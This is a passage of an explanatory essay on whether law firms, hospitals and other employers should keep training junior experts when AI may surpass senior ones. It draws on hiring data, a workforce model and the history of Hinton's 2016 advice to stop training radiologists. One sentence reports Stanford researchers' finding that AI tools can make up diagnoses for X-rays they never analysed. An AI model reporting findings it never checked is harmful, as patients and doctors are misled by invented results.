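# Whether to keep training human experts if AI may soon surpass them

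## How experts are trained and what AI has changed

In medicine, law, software engineering and other skilled professions, beginners study for years, then spend more years doing simple work under supervision. They take on harder cases as senior colleagues come to trust their work. Since about 2023, AI systems that read, write and program have taken over a growing share of the simple work, and people now disagree about whether professions should keep training beginners as before. Some expect that without entry-level jobs, nobody will be able to do the senior work later. Others expect AI to be able to do the senior work before today's beginners can.

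Suppose a law firm must decide in December 2026 how many graduates to hire for next autumn. For decades it put new lawyers on document review, reading thousands of a client's papers to find the few that matter, and clients paid for the hours. AI now does that reading faster. The graduates would cost the firm money for several years, and the best would be ready to run a large case in about 2037. A hospital filling its radiology training posts faces much the same decision, with scans in place of documents. Whether hiring makes sense depends on what a senior lawyer or radiologist will be worth in 2037, which nobody knows.

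### How senior judgment forms

*Senior judgment* is the ability to decide well in unclear or unusual cases, and people gain it mainly through practice. *The training crisis* (Roberts and Wilkins, 2026), an essay from Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, describes how lawyers gain it. Law school teaches the doctrine. A first-year lawyer then spends weeks on the documents for a company purchase and learns what a normal clause looks like, how the parties negotiate and where risks tend to be hidden. A senior partner harshly criticizes her draft and explains why. After hundreds of drafts and dozens of negotiations, clients start to trust her opinion on cases that could ruin a company. This sequence of education, junior work and supervised practice is the *expertise pipeline*.

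Roberts and Wilkins contrast this slow learning with skill in using AI, which people pick up in weeks or months. A senior partner who has ignored AI can catch up fairly quickly, but a junior who is fluent with AI and has never drafted a contract from scratch can't develop judgment that fast.

Training experts probably requires less drudgery than its defenders sometimes imply. Roberts and Wilkins admit that nobody has shown that reading documents at three in the morning, for years, is a good way to learn. Simulated negotiations, planned mentoring and AI feedback on drafts might replace part of that work. Roberts and Wilkins reply that people learn differently when a client's money or freedom is at stake. They point out that pilots have long trained in simulators but still fly as co-pilots before they can fly alone. This is a good argument for keeping some real work in the training, but it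 doesn't establish how much.

### The training lag in three professions

The *training lag* is the time from starting to train a person until that person can do senior work unaided. The figure is most certain for radiology, because licensing and certifying bodies set most of the steps. In the United States, a radiologist spends four years in medical school, one year in general clinical training and four years in a radiology residency, and many add a year of specialization. This takes nine or ten years after a first university degree. A hospital that takes on a doctor straight from medical school waits only the last five or six of those years. The British path takes about twelve years from the end of secondary school.

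An American law degree takes three years. Passing the bar examination then allows a graduate to practice, but a new lawyer is hardly ready to run a large case. Roberts and Wilkins put that readiness about a decade after the first year in a firm, so the lag is roughly thirteen years. Software engineering has no general license and no fixed course of study. Many engineers take a four-year degree, and employers often give the title of senior engineer after another five to eight years, but this is custom and varies a lot between companies. Ten years is a fair round number for all three professions, though only the radiologist's figure is based on formal rules.

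### The two products of junior work

A junior lawyer's document review yields a reviewed set of documents today and, some years later, a senior lawyer. The economists Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, call this the "dual purpose" of junior jobs, and they built a mathematical model around it. Let *N* be the number of seniors in a profession and *n* the number of juniors. Each year a fraction *d* of the seniors and a fraction *e* of the juniors leave. A junior with a full load of tasks becomes a senior within the year with probability *q*, and a junior with a partial load, a share *s* of a full one, does so with probability *qs*. Then, with the letters slightly simplified:

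seniors next year = (1 − *d*) *N* + (1 − *e*) *q s n*

AI can supply the output of juniors' work while removing the training they get from doing it. If AI does all the juniors' tasks, the share *s* that juniors do themselves falls to zero and nobody qualifies, however many juniors remain on the payroll. A profession that loses 5% of its seniors a year and gains no new ones shrinks from 100 seniors to about 60 in ten years.

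Friebel and colleagues used the model to examine what happens when AI makes workers more productive or helps juniors learn faster. When juniors have full loads and the number of seniors holds steady, the equation gives *d* / ((1 − *e*) *q*) juniors for every senior. Productivity does not appear in that formula, so an AI that only makes people faster does not change the long-run ratio. Before the profession settles at that ratio, though, firms may freeze junior hiring, run short of seniors some years later and then rush to hire juniors. The economists call the people who tried to enter during the freeze a "lost cohort". If AI helps juniors learn faster, *q* rises and the profession permanently needs fewer juniors for each senior.

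Much depends on whether AI speeds up learning or prevents it. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by researchers at Queen's University in Canada, argues that it prevents it. The article says that understanding comes from struggling with explanations and errors, so juniors whom AI spares that struggle produce more but master less. Employers who promote people based on their early output may then choose the wrong ones. The article has no data of its own, and the experiments that Friebel and colleagues review have mixed results. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that students with unrestricted AI did better while they had it and worse in exams without it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that AI helped inexperienced workers improve faster in a workplace that supported them. Whether AI helps juniors learn seems to depend on how they use it, which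 hiring figures don't measure.

### What has happened to junior hiring

The most detailed figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, for a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

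Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap is the headline result, and it was 15% in data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

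The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them; departures fell in both exposed and unexposed jobs. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where people mostly use it to help with tasks, employment is flat or rising, especially for older workers. These findings fit the idea that AI replaces textbook knowledge sooner than knowledge gained through practice, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

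The economists have good reasons for caution. Before any adjustments, employment growth for the youngest workers was 18 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The gap halved to 9 points when they adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, and fell to 8 when they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work. That last estimate has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the true figure could be zero. Education may be part of how AI affects employment, since graduates do the kind of work that language models do well, or it may be a separate explanation for the gap. Employment in exposed and unexposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is wider in the ADP records than in national surveys.

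Remote work is another rival explanation. The economists Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking countries. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reports their conclusion that the effect of AI largely disappears once they account for remote work. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the ADP data, their 18-point difference shrank only to 15. Lambert and Schindler count hires, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count people employed, which may explain part of the disagreement. Jobs that people can do from home are also easier to automate, as Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) notes, so the effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate.

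In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of October 8, 2026. Since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the tasks. They also found that fewer permanent contracts have ended, and that total employment has changed in much the same way at firms that use AI intensively as at other firms. Journal du Net put the fall in junior hiring in office occupations at 28%, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

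The evidence that AI is reducing employment is weaker in Canada. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study from January, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Growth was slower for people under 30, but the study could not determine whether AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population change or trade tensions with the United States explained recent trends. A second Statistics Canada study, published in the autumn, found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). However, the Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment has risen in highly exposed occupations since 2019, mainly because unemployed people have more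 trouble getting hired in them.

It seems safe to say that the way into many exposed occupations has narrowed. How much of the narrowing AI has caused remains open.

### From fewer juniors to fewer seniors

The share of future seniors who will be missing could be smaller or larger than the 19% gap among 22- to 25-year-olds. Some of the young people whom firms turned away will enter the same profession at 27, and others have gone into different work. A profession may also need fewer seniors if AI makes each one more productive. But the payroll records do not distinguish juniors who are learning from those who learn nothing because AI does the thinking, and none of these studies measured what anyone learned. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their work, the Stanford economists say they do not know whether the pattern will accelerate,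 stabilize or reverse.

The loss of senior experts would in any case take years to appear. Suppose a profession loses 5% of its seniors a year and, from 2024 on, takes in 19% fewer beginners than it needs to replace them. The number of seniors holds steady for about ten years, because people who started before 2024 are still coming through. It then falls, and by 2044 the profession has about 92 seniors for every 100 it had before. If it had taken no beginners from 2024 on, it would have about 60.

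### The warning and the reply

In August 2025, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business AWS, gave the best-known version of the common warning that firms that stop hiring juniors will later lack experienced staff. He had heard business leaders say that AI could replace all their junior staff, and he called this "the dumbest thing I've ever heard" (transcribed by Willison, 2025). He said juniors are cheap and take readily to AI tools, and asked "how's that going to work" ten years on, with "no one that has built up or learned anything". He still held this view in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Roberts and Wilkins make the same case for law, and add that a firm can hope to hire lawyers whom somebody else has trained.

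Garman assumes in his question that companies will still need trained people ten years from now. This is disputed because AI also has those ten years to improve. Ford's chief executive Jim Farley, whom Fortune quotes alongside Garman, expects AI to eliminate half of white-collar jobs, and a cut that deep would be unlikely to affect only junior staff. The model of Friebel and colleagues cannot settle whether companies will still need human experts, because in it people do all the senior work and AI only helps them work faster or learn sooner.

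A field's *overtaking date* is the date when AI begins to do the field's senior work better than its senior experts do. "Better" can mean greater *capability*, which is how good a system's output is when the system works, or greater *reliability*, which is how often it works as intended. A system may surpass the experts in capability long before it surpasses them in reliability. An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and is best given as a probability for each year.

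If the overtaking date for law comes before 2037, a graduate who starts next autumn will become senior when AI already does the work better. She may still be useful because somebody may have to answer for decisions. That can involve *accountability*, the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences, and *liability*, the legal obligation to pay for harm or take punishment for it. She may also be part of the *fallback*, the people who can do or check the work when the AI is wrong, unavailable or outside its competence, or provide *oversight*, which is people's ability to judge, correct or stop what an AI system does. Her *residual value* is her worth after the overtaking date as a share of her worth before it. The firm can hire her without thinking much about AI timelines if that share is close to one, but if it is close to zero, her ten years of training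 will be worthwhile only if the overtaking date is late.

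## The argument that training new experts is no longer worth it

If a new lawyer's residual value will be close to zero in 2037, the firm has little reason to hire her next autumn. Several well-known people now apply this reasoning to whole professions, usually in a sentence or two on a podcast or a conference stage, and they leave most of the steps out. With the steps filled in, the argument has four premises:

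1. By some date, AI will do a field's senior work better than its senior experts do.
2. People who start training today will become senior after that date.
3. From that date on, human experts will add less than they cost.
4. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, the profession can resume training in time.

The conclusion is that the profession should stop training beginners now, or train far fewer of them.

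### What would have to be true

The argument holds only if AI surpasses senior experts at their whole job. An AI that is better than radiologists at finding pneumonia on chest X-rays is not enough if radiologists also decide which scan to order and what to tell the surgeon. The AI must also be reliable, since a hospital still needs experts if the system fails every tenth night.

Whether trainees will finish too late depends on how far along they are. A student who starts American medical school in 2027 will become a radiologist in 2036 or 2037. A doctor who goes straight from medical school into radiology training in 2027 will finish in 2032 or 2033. If AI surpasses radiologists in 2034, the student will finish too late, while the doctor will have a year or two of full usefulness. The argument doesn't require trainees to finish after AI surpasses them, because one or two useful years would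 hardly justify the training either.

A specialist who slightly improves an AI's decisions is useful but may earn more than the improvement is worth. Training a beginner may not be worth the cost even when keeping a qualified expert is. A hospital deciding whether to keep a radiologist compares her work with her salary, because nobody can recover the money already spent on training her. A beginner's training still has to be paid for. However, beginners do useful work while they learn, and a hospital may want residents just to cover the night shifts. The argument is therefore strongest in fields where AI already does the juniors' work.

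Resuming training in time is probably the hardest condition to meet. Someone has to notice the mistake early, enough seniors have to be left to teach, and young people have to trust a profession that recently turned them away. The long training lag supports the argument by making it more likely that AI will be ready before the trainee is, but it also slows recovery if stopping was a mistake. A profession with a ten-year lag that discovers its mistake in 2032 gets its first new seniors in 2042. Defenders of the argument can reply that the existing seniors will cover the gap, which is plausible if the pause is short and most of them are far from retirement.

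### Who makes the argument

Elon Musk gave the bluntest version of this argument in January 2026, on a podcast hosted by Peter Diamandis of the X Prize Foundation. Musk said that becoming a good doctor takes a "super long time", and he expected robots to be better than human surgeons within three years, better than almost all of them within four and beyond comparison within five. Fortune reported that he expected Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots that are great surgeons to outnumber all the surgeons on Earth by 2030. When Diamandis asked whether people should then not go to medical school, Musk answered "Yes. Pointless," and added that he would say the same of "any form of education", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Going To Medical School Is "Pointless". Here's Why*.

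If Musk's dates are right, nobody who starts medical school now will finish in time. He supports the dates by multiplying the projected growth of AI software, AI chips and mechanical skill, and he stands to profit from selling the robot. Fortune noted that Tesla had already missed ambitious production targets for it. The exchange doesn't address where doctors would come from if the robots arrived late.

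Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, relies more on the training lag. Fore (2025), in *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*, reports his view that law and medical degrees take so long, compared with the pace of AI, that students may be "throwing away" years of their lives. Tarifi also complained that medical schools teach outdated material and rely on memorization, but a better curriculum would answer that separate complaint. According to Entrepreneur, the venture capitalist Victor Lazarte similarly predicted in 2025 that AI would take over the entry-level jobs of recent law graduates within three years. His forecast does not extend to senior work, so if he is right and AI then stalls, law firms will be in the trouble that Garman warned about.

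At least one medical graduate has acted on the argument by skipping residency. On Doximity, a professional network for doctors, the graduate explains the choice with scores from a benchmark called Radiology's Last Exam. Board-certified radiologists score 83% on it and residents 45%. Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 30%, and by January 2026 Gemini 3.0 Pro, which has no special training in radiology, scored 51%. The graduate calls this a gain of 27 points in twelve months, although the two scores are only 21 points apart. Even at 21 points a year, AI would match the radiologists' score in about a year and a half, well before a new resident could finish training. But two scores are weak evidence for a trend, and the remaining 32 points may be much harder to gain than the earlier ones.

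A radiologist made the same case in September 2026, though only a secondhand account is available. *The Grouser in the Radiology Reading Room* (Postal, 2026) retells a social media story about an unnamed "senior attending", a fully qualified radiologist who supervises trainees. He opposed accepting new residents because he believed they would not be able to compete with AI by the time they graduated. He thought it a disservice to lead anyone into four or more years of training with nothing at the end.

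Eric Postal, also a radiologist, agreed only that the attending himself should have no contact with trainees. Residents can't choose whom they sit beside for days at a time, and a teacher who tells them their careers are doomed will teach them badly. Postal acknowledged that the attending might have been venting on a bad day, and he suspects that many such posts come from trolls or bots.

This is sensible advice about running a residency program, but it doesn't address the attending's forecast. The closest thing to a rebuttal was an early commenter's remark that nobody can predict the future. That is true, but it's no reason to assume that AI will arrive later than the attending expects. The attending was also arguing from the interests of the residents, who would lose years of their lives to training. A health system could want more young doctors to enter residency than would be wise for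 the doctors themselves.

### The most careful version

Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, make a more careful case for the first premise in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. They consider only the cognitive side of medicine, and they expect AI that works without a doctor to be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030" (quoted in Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). According to epocrates, a medical reference service, they think AI alone will probably soon provide better care at five basic cognitive tasks.

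Emanuel and Khosla argue that once AI is consistently better than people at a task, it also does better alone than with a person. They dispute the common view that the best care will always come from a doctor with an AI. The physician Robert Wachter, for instance, has described care by AI alone as medicine's "economy class". In the passage that Medical Economics quotes, Emanuel and Khosla argue that people who step in to correct the AI's errors are likely to make its performance worse.

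If they are right, one of the main reasons experts would still be useful no longer holds. The opposing intuition is that people and machines miss different things. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives a hypothetical example in Knowable Magazine in which an AI detects 95% of the lung nodules on chest scans and radiologists detect 90%. The radiologist will still catch some of the nodules the AI missed. If their misses were completely unrelated, the two together would catch 99.5%. But the radiologist also has to know when to overrule the AI, and every wrong correction reduces that gain. Only tests on real patients can show which effect is larger, and the answer could easily vary by task.

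The replies to the essay were mixed. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would really want an emergency room to leave them to a language model. This is a fair point about what patients want in 2026, though their preferences may change if the AI's results are better. The physician Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, finds a reason for caution in medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement. The oncologist Vinay Prasad found the thesis plausible. He accepts the common claim that patients will always need a human touch, but guesses that an oncologist may spend only 5% of the week on conversations about the end of life. He adds that a nurse or a general doctor could have many of those conversations, which means a human role can survive without the decade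 of specialist training.

Emanuel and Khosla's forecast is much narrower than the first premise. AI could take over some workflows by 2030 and leave most of a specialist's job in place, and doctors would still perform physical procedures. According to the epocrates summary, medical schools still train students for tasks that the two expect AI to do. That is a reason to change the training, and many medical educators agree. At a meeting in November 2026, two educators and an AI expert urged schools to do so quickly, according to AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care*. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, sees little reason for radiologists to keep doing repetitive tasks that AI does reliably, but she warns that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. In her view, radiologists still need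 training, but AI changes what they should learn.

### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

The argument has had one long public test, in radiology. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. He compared them to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. Wachter's *Premature Autopsy* quotes most of the passage. A slightly paraphrased version in the forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* includes a qualification that people often leave out, "it might be ten years", and that longer deadline passed last month.

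The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that two other eminent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, were on stage with Hinton and that neither objected. Gans found the argument compelling at the time.

Hinton's remarks cover more of the four premises than Musk's do. He predicted when AI would surpass radiologists, and he added that there were "plenty of radiologists already", which is a reason to think a pause would be safe. But his advice depended heavily on whether AI would take five years or ten. A doctor who left medical school in 2017 would have finished radiology training in 2022 or 2023, after the five-year date but three or four years before the ten-year one. College students had further to go. A physician who wrote about Hinton's advice in The New Republic in 2024 had been a college junior when Hinton gave it, and was still in the second year of residency.

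### What happened to radiologists

American hospitals did not take the advice. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reported that residency programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. They set another record in 2026. The figures below are results of the annual match between medical graduates and residency programs, published by the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The totals combine places that start in the first year after medical school with those that start in the second.

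| Year | Diagnostic places offered | Diagnostic places left unfilled | Interventional places offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,129 | 1 | 168 |
| 2023 | 1,149 | 0 | 176 |
| 2024 | 1,162 | 4 | 188 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 19 | 202 |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 25 | 238 |

Most of the conflicting totals for radiology residency places differ because only some include interventional radiologists, who use imaging to guide procedures inside the body and have their own places. Deena Mousa describes the 1,208 places as covering all radiology specialties, but the number includes only diagnostic radiology. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) gives a total of 1,478 for both kinds in 2026, 5% more than the year before. (AuntMinnie's figures add up to 1,477.) APDR, the association of radiology program directors, uses a slightly wider count of diagnostic places and found a 12% rise from 2018 to 2025.

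Students' interest in radiology has been less steady than hospitals'. Wachter reports that graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of radiology residency places in 2020, though the specialty had always been very competitive. By 2022 programs were filling almost every place. Radiology Business found fewer applicants in 2026, and the number of empty places has risen slowly, though 98% of diagnostic places still filled. Some radiologists worry that forecasts like Hinton's discourage students and so worsen the shortage.

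Two surveys show radiologists' pay rising much faster than prices, though their averages for 2025 differ by nearly $40,000. The first is by Medscape, a medical news site. Mousa and Gans both cite its early figures, which gave an average of $520,000 and ranked radiology second among medical specialties. Medscape later corrected these to $526,000 and third place (Radiology Business, *Medscape drops radiology to 3rd highest paid specialty*). Its next survey kept radiology third and put average pay at $571,000 for 2025, a rise of about 9% in a year (AuntMinnie, *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*). The second survey, by Doximity, found an average of $571,749 a year earlier (AuntMinnie, *Doximity*). It then found a further rise of 6.6% in 2025, which would bring the average to about $609,000.

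Employers also have trouble finding radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, counts 7,469 open job postings in May 2026, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. The economist Christoph Herpfer told him that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% in ten years. (The 26% growth that Knowable Magazine mentions is a projection for the next three decades.) Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so the work has grown faster than the workforce.

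The shortage of radiologists is often confused with a shortage of imaging technologists. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than a region of its size should have. Technologists operate the scanners and do not interpret the images, so their shortage is little evidence for or against Hinton's forecast.

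Pay and vacancies are better evidence of demand for radiologists than the number of radiologists. Residency places limit how many new radiologists there can be, so the number could have kept growing for years even if hospitals had wanted fewer. But pay would then have fallen and jobs would have been scarce, whereas pay rose and jobs were plentiful. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, the shortage would now be considerably worse.

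### Which premises failed

Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would read medical images better than people do, from his recommendation to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise and has come partly true. The recommendation depended on how hospitals, insurers and patients behave, which Hinton knew much less about.

In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Within a few years companies were selling models that beat radiologists on benchmarks for many other conditions. But most of these models detect one finding in one kind of image. A radiologist who wanted AI help throughout a normal day would have to switch between dozens of them and know what to use each one for. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans. There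 are few models for the spine or the thyroid, partly because developers lack enough labeled examples.

The models also do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks. Mousa found that, among models whose makers reported the number of test sites in 2024, 38% had been tested at a single hospital. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from elsewhere, because equipment and record-keeping vary between hospitals. Developers also tend to train on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, which are also the easiest cases for doctors. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

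Earlier software for detecting breast cancer had also disappointed. It did well in trials in the 1990s, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998. By 2010 it was used on about 74% of American mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics from 1998 to 2002, the clinics that used it did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists who used the software's prompts found about half of the cancers, while specialists without them found 68%. Many of those with prompts seem to have assumed that an image without a prompt was clean. The trial gives some support to Emanuel and Khosla's view that a person and a machine can do worse together, but here the person alone did better than the pair.

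So AI had not surpassed radiologists at their whole job by 2021, or by 2025. The premise that experts would add less than they cost was even more clearly wrong, for several reasons. Better image reading by AI would have removed only some of those reasons.

One reason is that radiologists do much more than read images. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time reading them and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. If an AI took over all of the reading and nothing else, each radiologist could handle 1 / 0.64 = 1.56 times as many cases, assuming the other work grows in step with the number of scans. Demand would then have to rise by 56% to keep them all busy. But the study is old and covered only hospital staff. Many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images, so an AI that read well could do most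 of their work.

A 56% rise is large but has precedent. When hospitals switched from film to digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. Hospitals didn't lay off radiologists. Doctors ordered more scans because the results came back sooner, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Scanners also improved in those years, so the switch to digital images explains only part of that increase. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when greater efficiency leads people to use more of something. The extra demand helps radiologists only as long as each additional scan still takes some of their time.

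Rules and insurance also favor keeping a physician involved. To sell software that assists a radiologist, a company only has to show the FDA that it performs as well as products already on the market. For software that works alone, the company must also show that it will reject any scan it can't handle. One of the few autonomous products, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It is only for adults with no earlier diagnosis, and it refers the patient to a specialist if the photograph is poor. Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurers, pay for a radiology scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. The maker of IDx-DR had to offer clinics its own guarantee.

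Nobody tested the premise that training could resume in time, because hospitals never stopped it.

### Whether the lesson still holds

Hinton has since changed his mind about part of this. He told the New York Times in 2025 that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the timing but right about the direction. He now says AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*). Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he has also said he misjudged the timing by about a factor of three.

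Hinton's corrected forecast triples his original five years, which moves the date from 2021 to 2031. A doctor who enters radiology training straight from medical school in 2027 will finish in 2032 or 2033. Taken at face value, the corrected date means that today's beginners will qualify just after AI has overtaken them, as the original date implied for the beginners of 2017. Hinton doesn't draw this conclusion, since he expects radiologists to work alongside AI. But the failure of his first forecast, which some people cite as a reason to keep training radiologists, doesn't show that the corrected one will also fail.

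The technology has also changed. Several of the obstacles Mousa describes apply to models that look for one thing, whereas a general model can take different kinds of scan, answer questions about them in ordinary language and read the patient's history. On Radiology's Last Exam, Gemini 3.0 Pro did better than residents and much worse than qualified radiologists. That score is almost a year old, and newer models have probably beaten it. There are also more specialized products. Mousa counted more than 700 radiology models with FDA clearance in 2025, and Knowable Magazine's figures for early 2026 imply about 1,050. Knowable concludes that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists in reading some images. A 2026 Swedish study of breast screening, mentioned in Smithsonian magazine's *How AI Will Reshape Radiology*, found benefits from AI assistance, but radiologists were still involved, so it did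 not test whether AI can read the scans without them.

Some hospital executives believe AI can do at least part of radiologists' work. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that his hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if the rules allowed, as Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reported. He would let AI read mammograms and X-rays first and have radiologists check only the abnormal ones. David Lubarsky, who heads another New York hospital network, said that when its AI clears a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000.

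Lubarsky's number is less impressive than it sounds, because few of the women who come for screening have cancer. If 5 in 1,000 do, a program that cleared everyone would be wrong 50 times in 10,000. Reducing that to 3 is still a very good result, but a program can do it by flagging a great many healthy women, and Lubarsky did not say how many his program flags.

Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practices in San Diego, predicted that reading scans with AI alone would immediately harm and kill patients. Jack Brunner, the director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. The article *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* also cites Stanford researchers who found that AI tools can make up diagnoses for X-rays they never analyzed. That would be alarming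 in a system that works alone, because nobody else would have looked at the image. It is hard to say how often this happens with the products hospitals buy. Suhail's prediction seems too sweeping for low-risk mammograms if Lubarsky's figure is right, though it may well be true of harder scans.

Katz's plan would need fewer radiologists and would change how they learn. Trainees today learn what is normal by looking at scans of thousands of healthy patients, but under the plan they would see only the abnormal scans. A hospital that adopted the plan would have to find another way to teach what is normal or accept that its future radiologists will be worse at the cases that AI passes on to them.

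Gans takes more comfort from radiology than these developments seem to justify. He compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine: a canary may die for many reasons, but a living one shows that the air is safe. Radiologists had the job that looked most exposed to AI, and they are thriving, so he is more confident about everyone else. But their success is evidence only about the AI they have faced, which for most of the past ten years was software that could answer one question at a time. Herpfer is more careful. He expects most jobs to be reasonably safe in the medium run as long as AI doesn't make a "quantum leap" to general intelligence, a leap that people like Musk are forecasting. Mousa likewise offers radiology as a guide to the first years after a good benchmark score, and accepts that a sharp rise in AI's abilities could change things.

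The obstacles that protected radiologists will not all last equally long. Better models can do away with narrow tools, and perhaps with the gap between how tools perform on benchmarks and in hospitals. Legislators and insurers can drop the requirement for a physician's signature whenever they choose, and Katz is already asking them to. Conversations with other doctors and hands-on procedures may take longer to automate, but a hospital might not need someone with a radiologist's full training for all of them. For a hospital choosing its residents for 2027, the record since 2016 is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain about when AI will replace radiologists, but it is weaker evidence about what a radiologist will be worth in 2033.

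## What it means for AI to surpass a senior expert

In 2017 an AI model beat a panel of radiologists at finding pneumonia, and nine years later American hospitals still can't hire enough radiologists. Part of the explanation is that people use "better than an expert" for four different achievements:

- *Better on set cases.* AI gives more right answers than experts do when somebody else has chosen the cases, gathered the facts and settled what counts as right.
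- *Better across the whole job.* AI also does the work around those answers, such as working out what the problem is, finding missing facts, persuading people and following a case for months.
- *Reliably better.* AI keeps this up day after day, including in the rare cases for which people most want a senior expert.
- *Trusted to act alone.* Laws, insurers and customers let AI work without a qualified person approving what it does.

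### Four dates in one career

Suppose an American student starts medical school in 2027 to become an internist, a doctor who diagnoses and treats adults' illnesses without surgery. After four years of medical school and three of residency, she qualifies in 2034. Suppose also that AI beats internists on written cases in 2026, does their whole job better on an ordinary day from 2031, is reliably better from 2036 and may legally work alone from 2041. Only the 2026 date is based on evidence, and the others are invented. She would then qualify three years after AI became better on ordinary days, two years before it is reliably better and seven years before a hospital can legally run a ward without internists.

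Whether she trained for nothing depends on which date counts as the one when AI overtakes experts, and people who argue against training tend to use the earliest date throughout. Their first two premises are that AI will overtake a field's senior experts and that today's beginners will mature too late. Both are true only if AI is reliably better across the whole job, so the overtaking date here is 2036. The medical graduate who skipped residency because of scores on Radiology's Last Exam was relying on a test of set cases, not of the whole job.

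The premise that experts will add less than they cost usually also requires that AI be allowed to act without an expert's approval. A hospital that needs a doctor's approval has to pay a doctor even if she barely improves the decision, though she may not need as much training. The premise that training could resume in time can hold even if AI isn't better in any sense, as long as people find that out early enough.

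The four dates can also come in a different order. For example, the eye-screening program IDx-DR works without a doctor, although no AI does an eye doctor's whole job. An employer with no regulator to satisfy can also give work to an unreliable AI just because it is cheap.

### Set cases in medicine and forecasting

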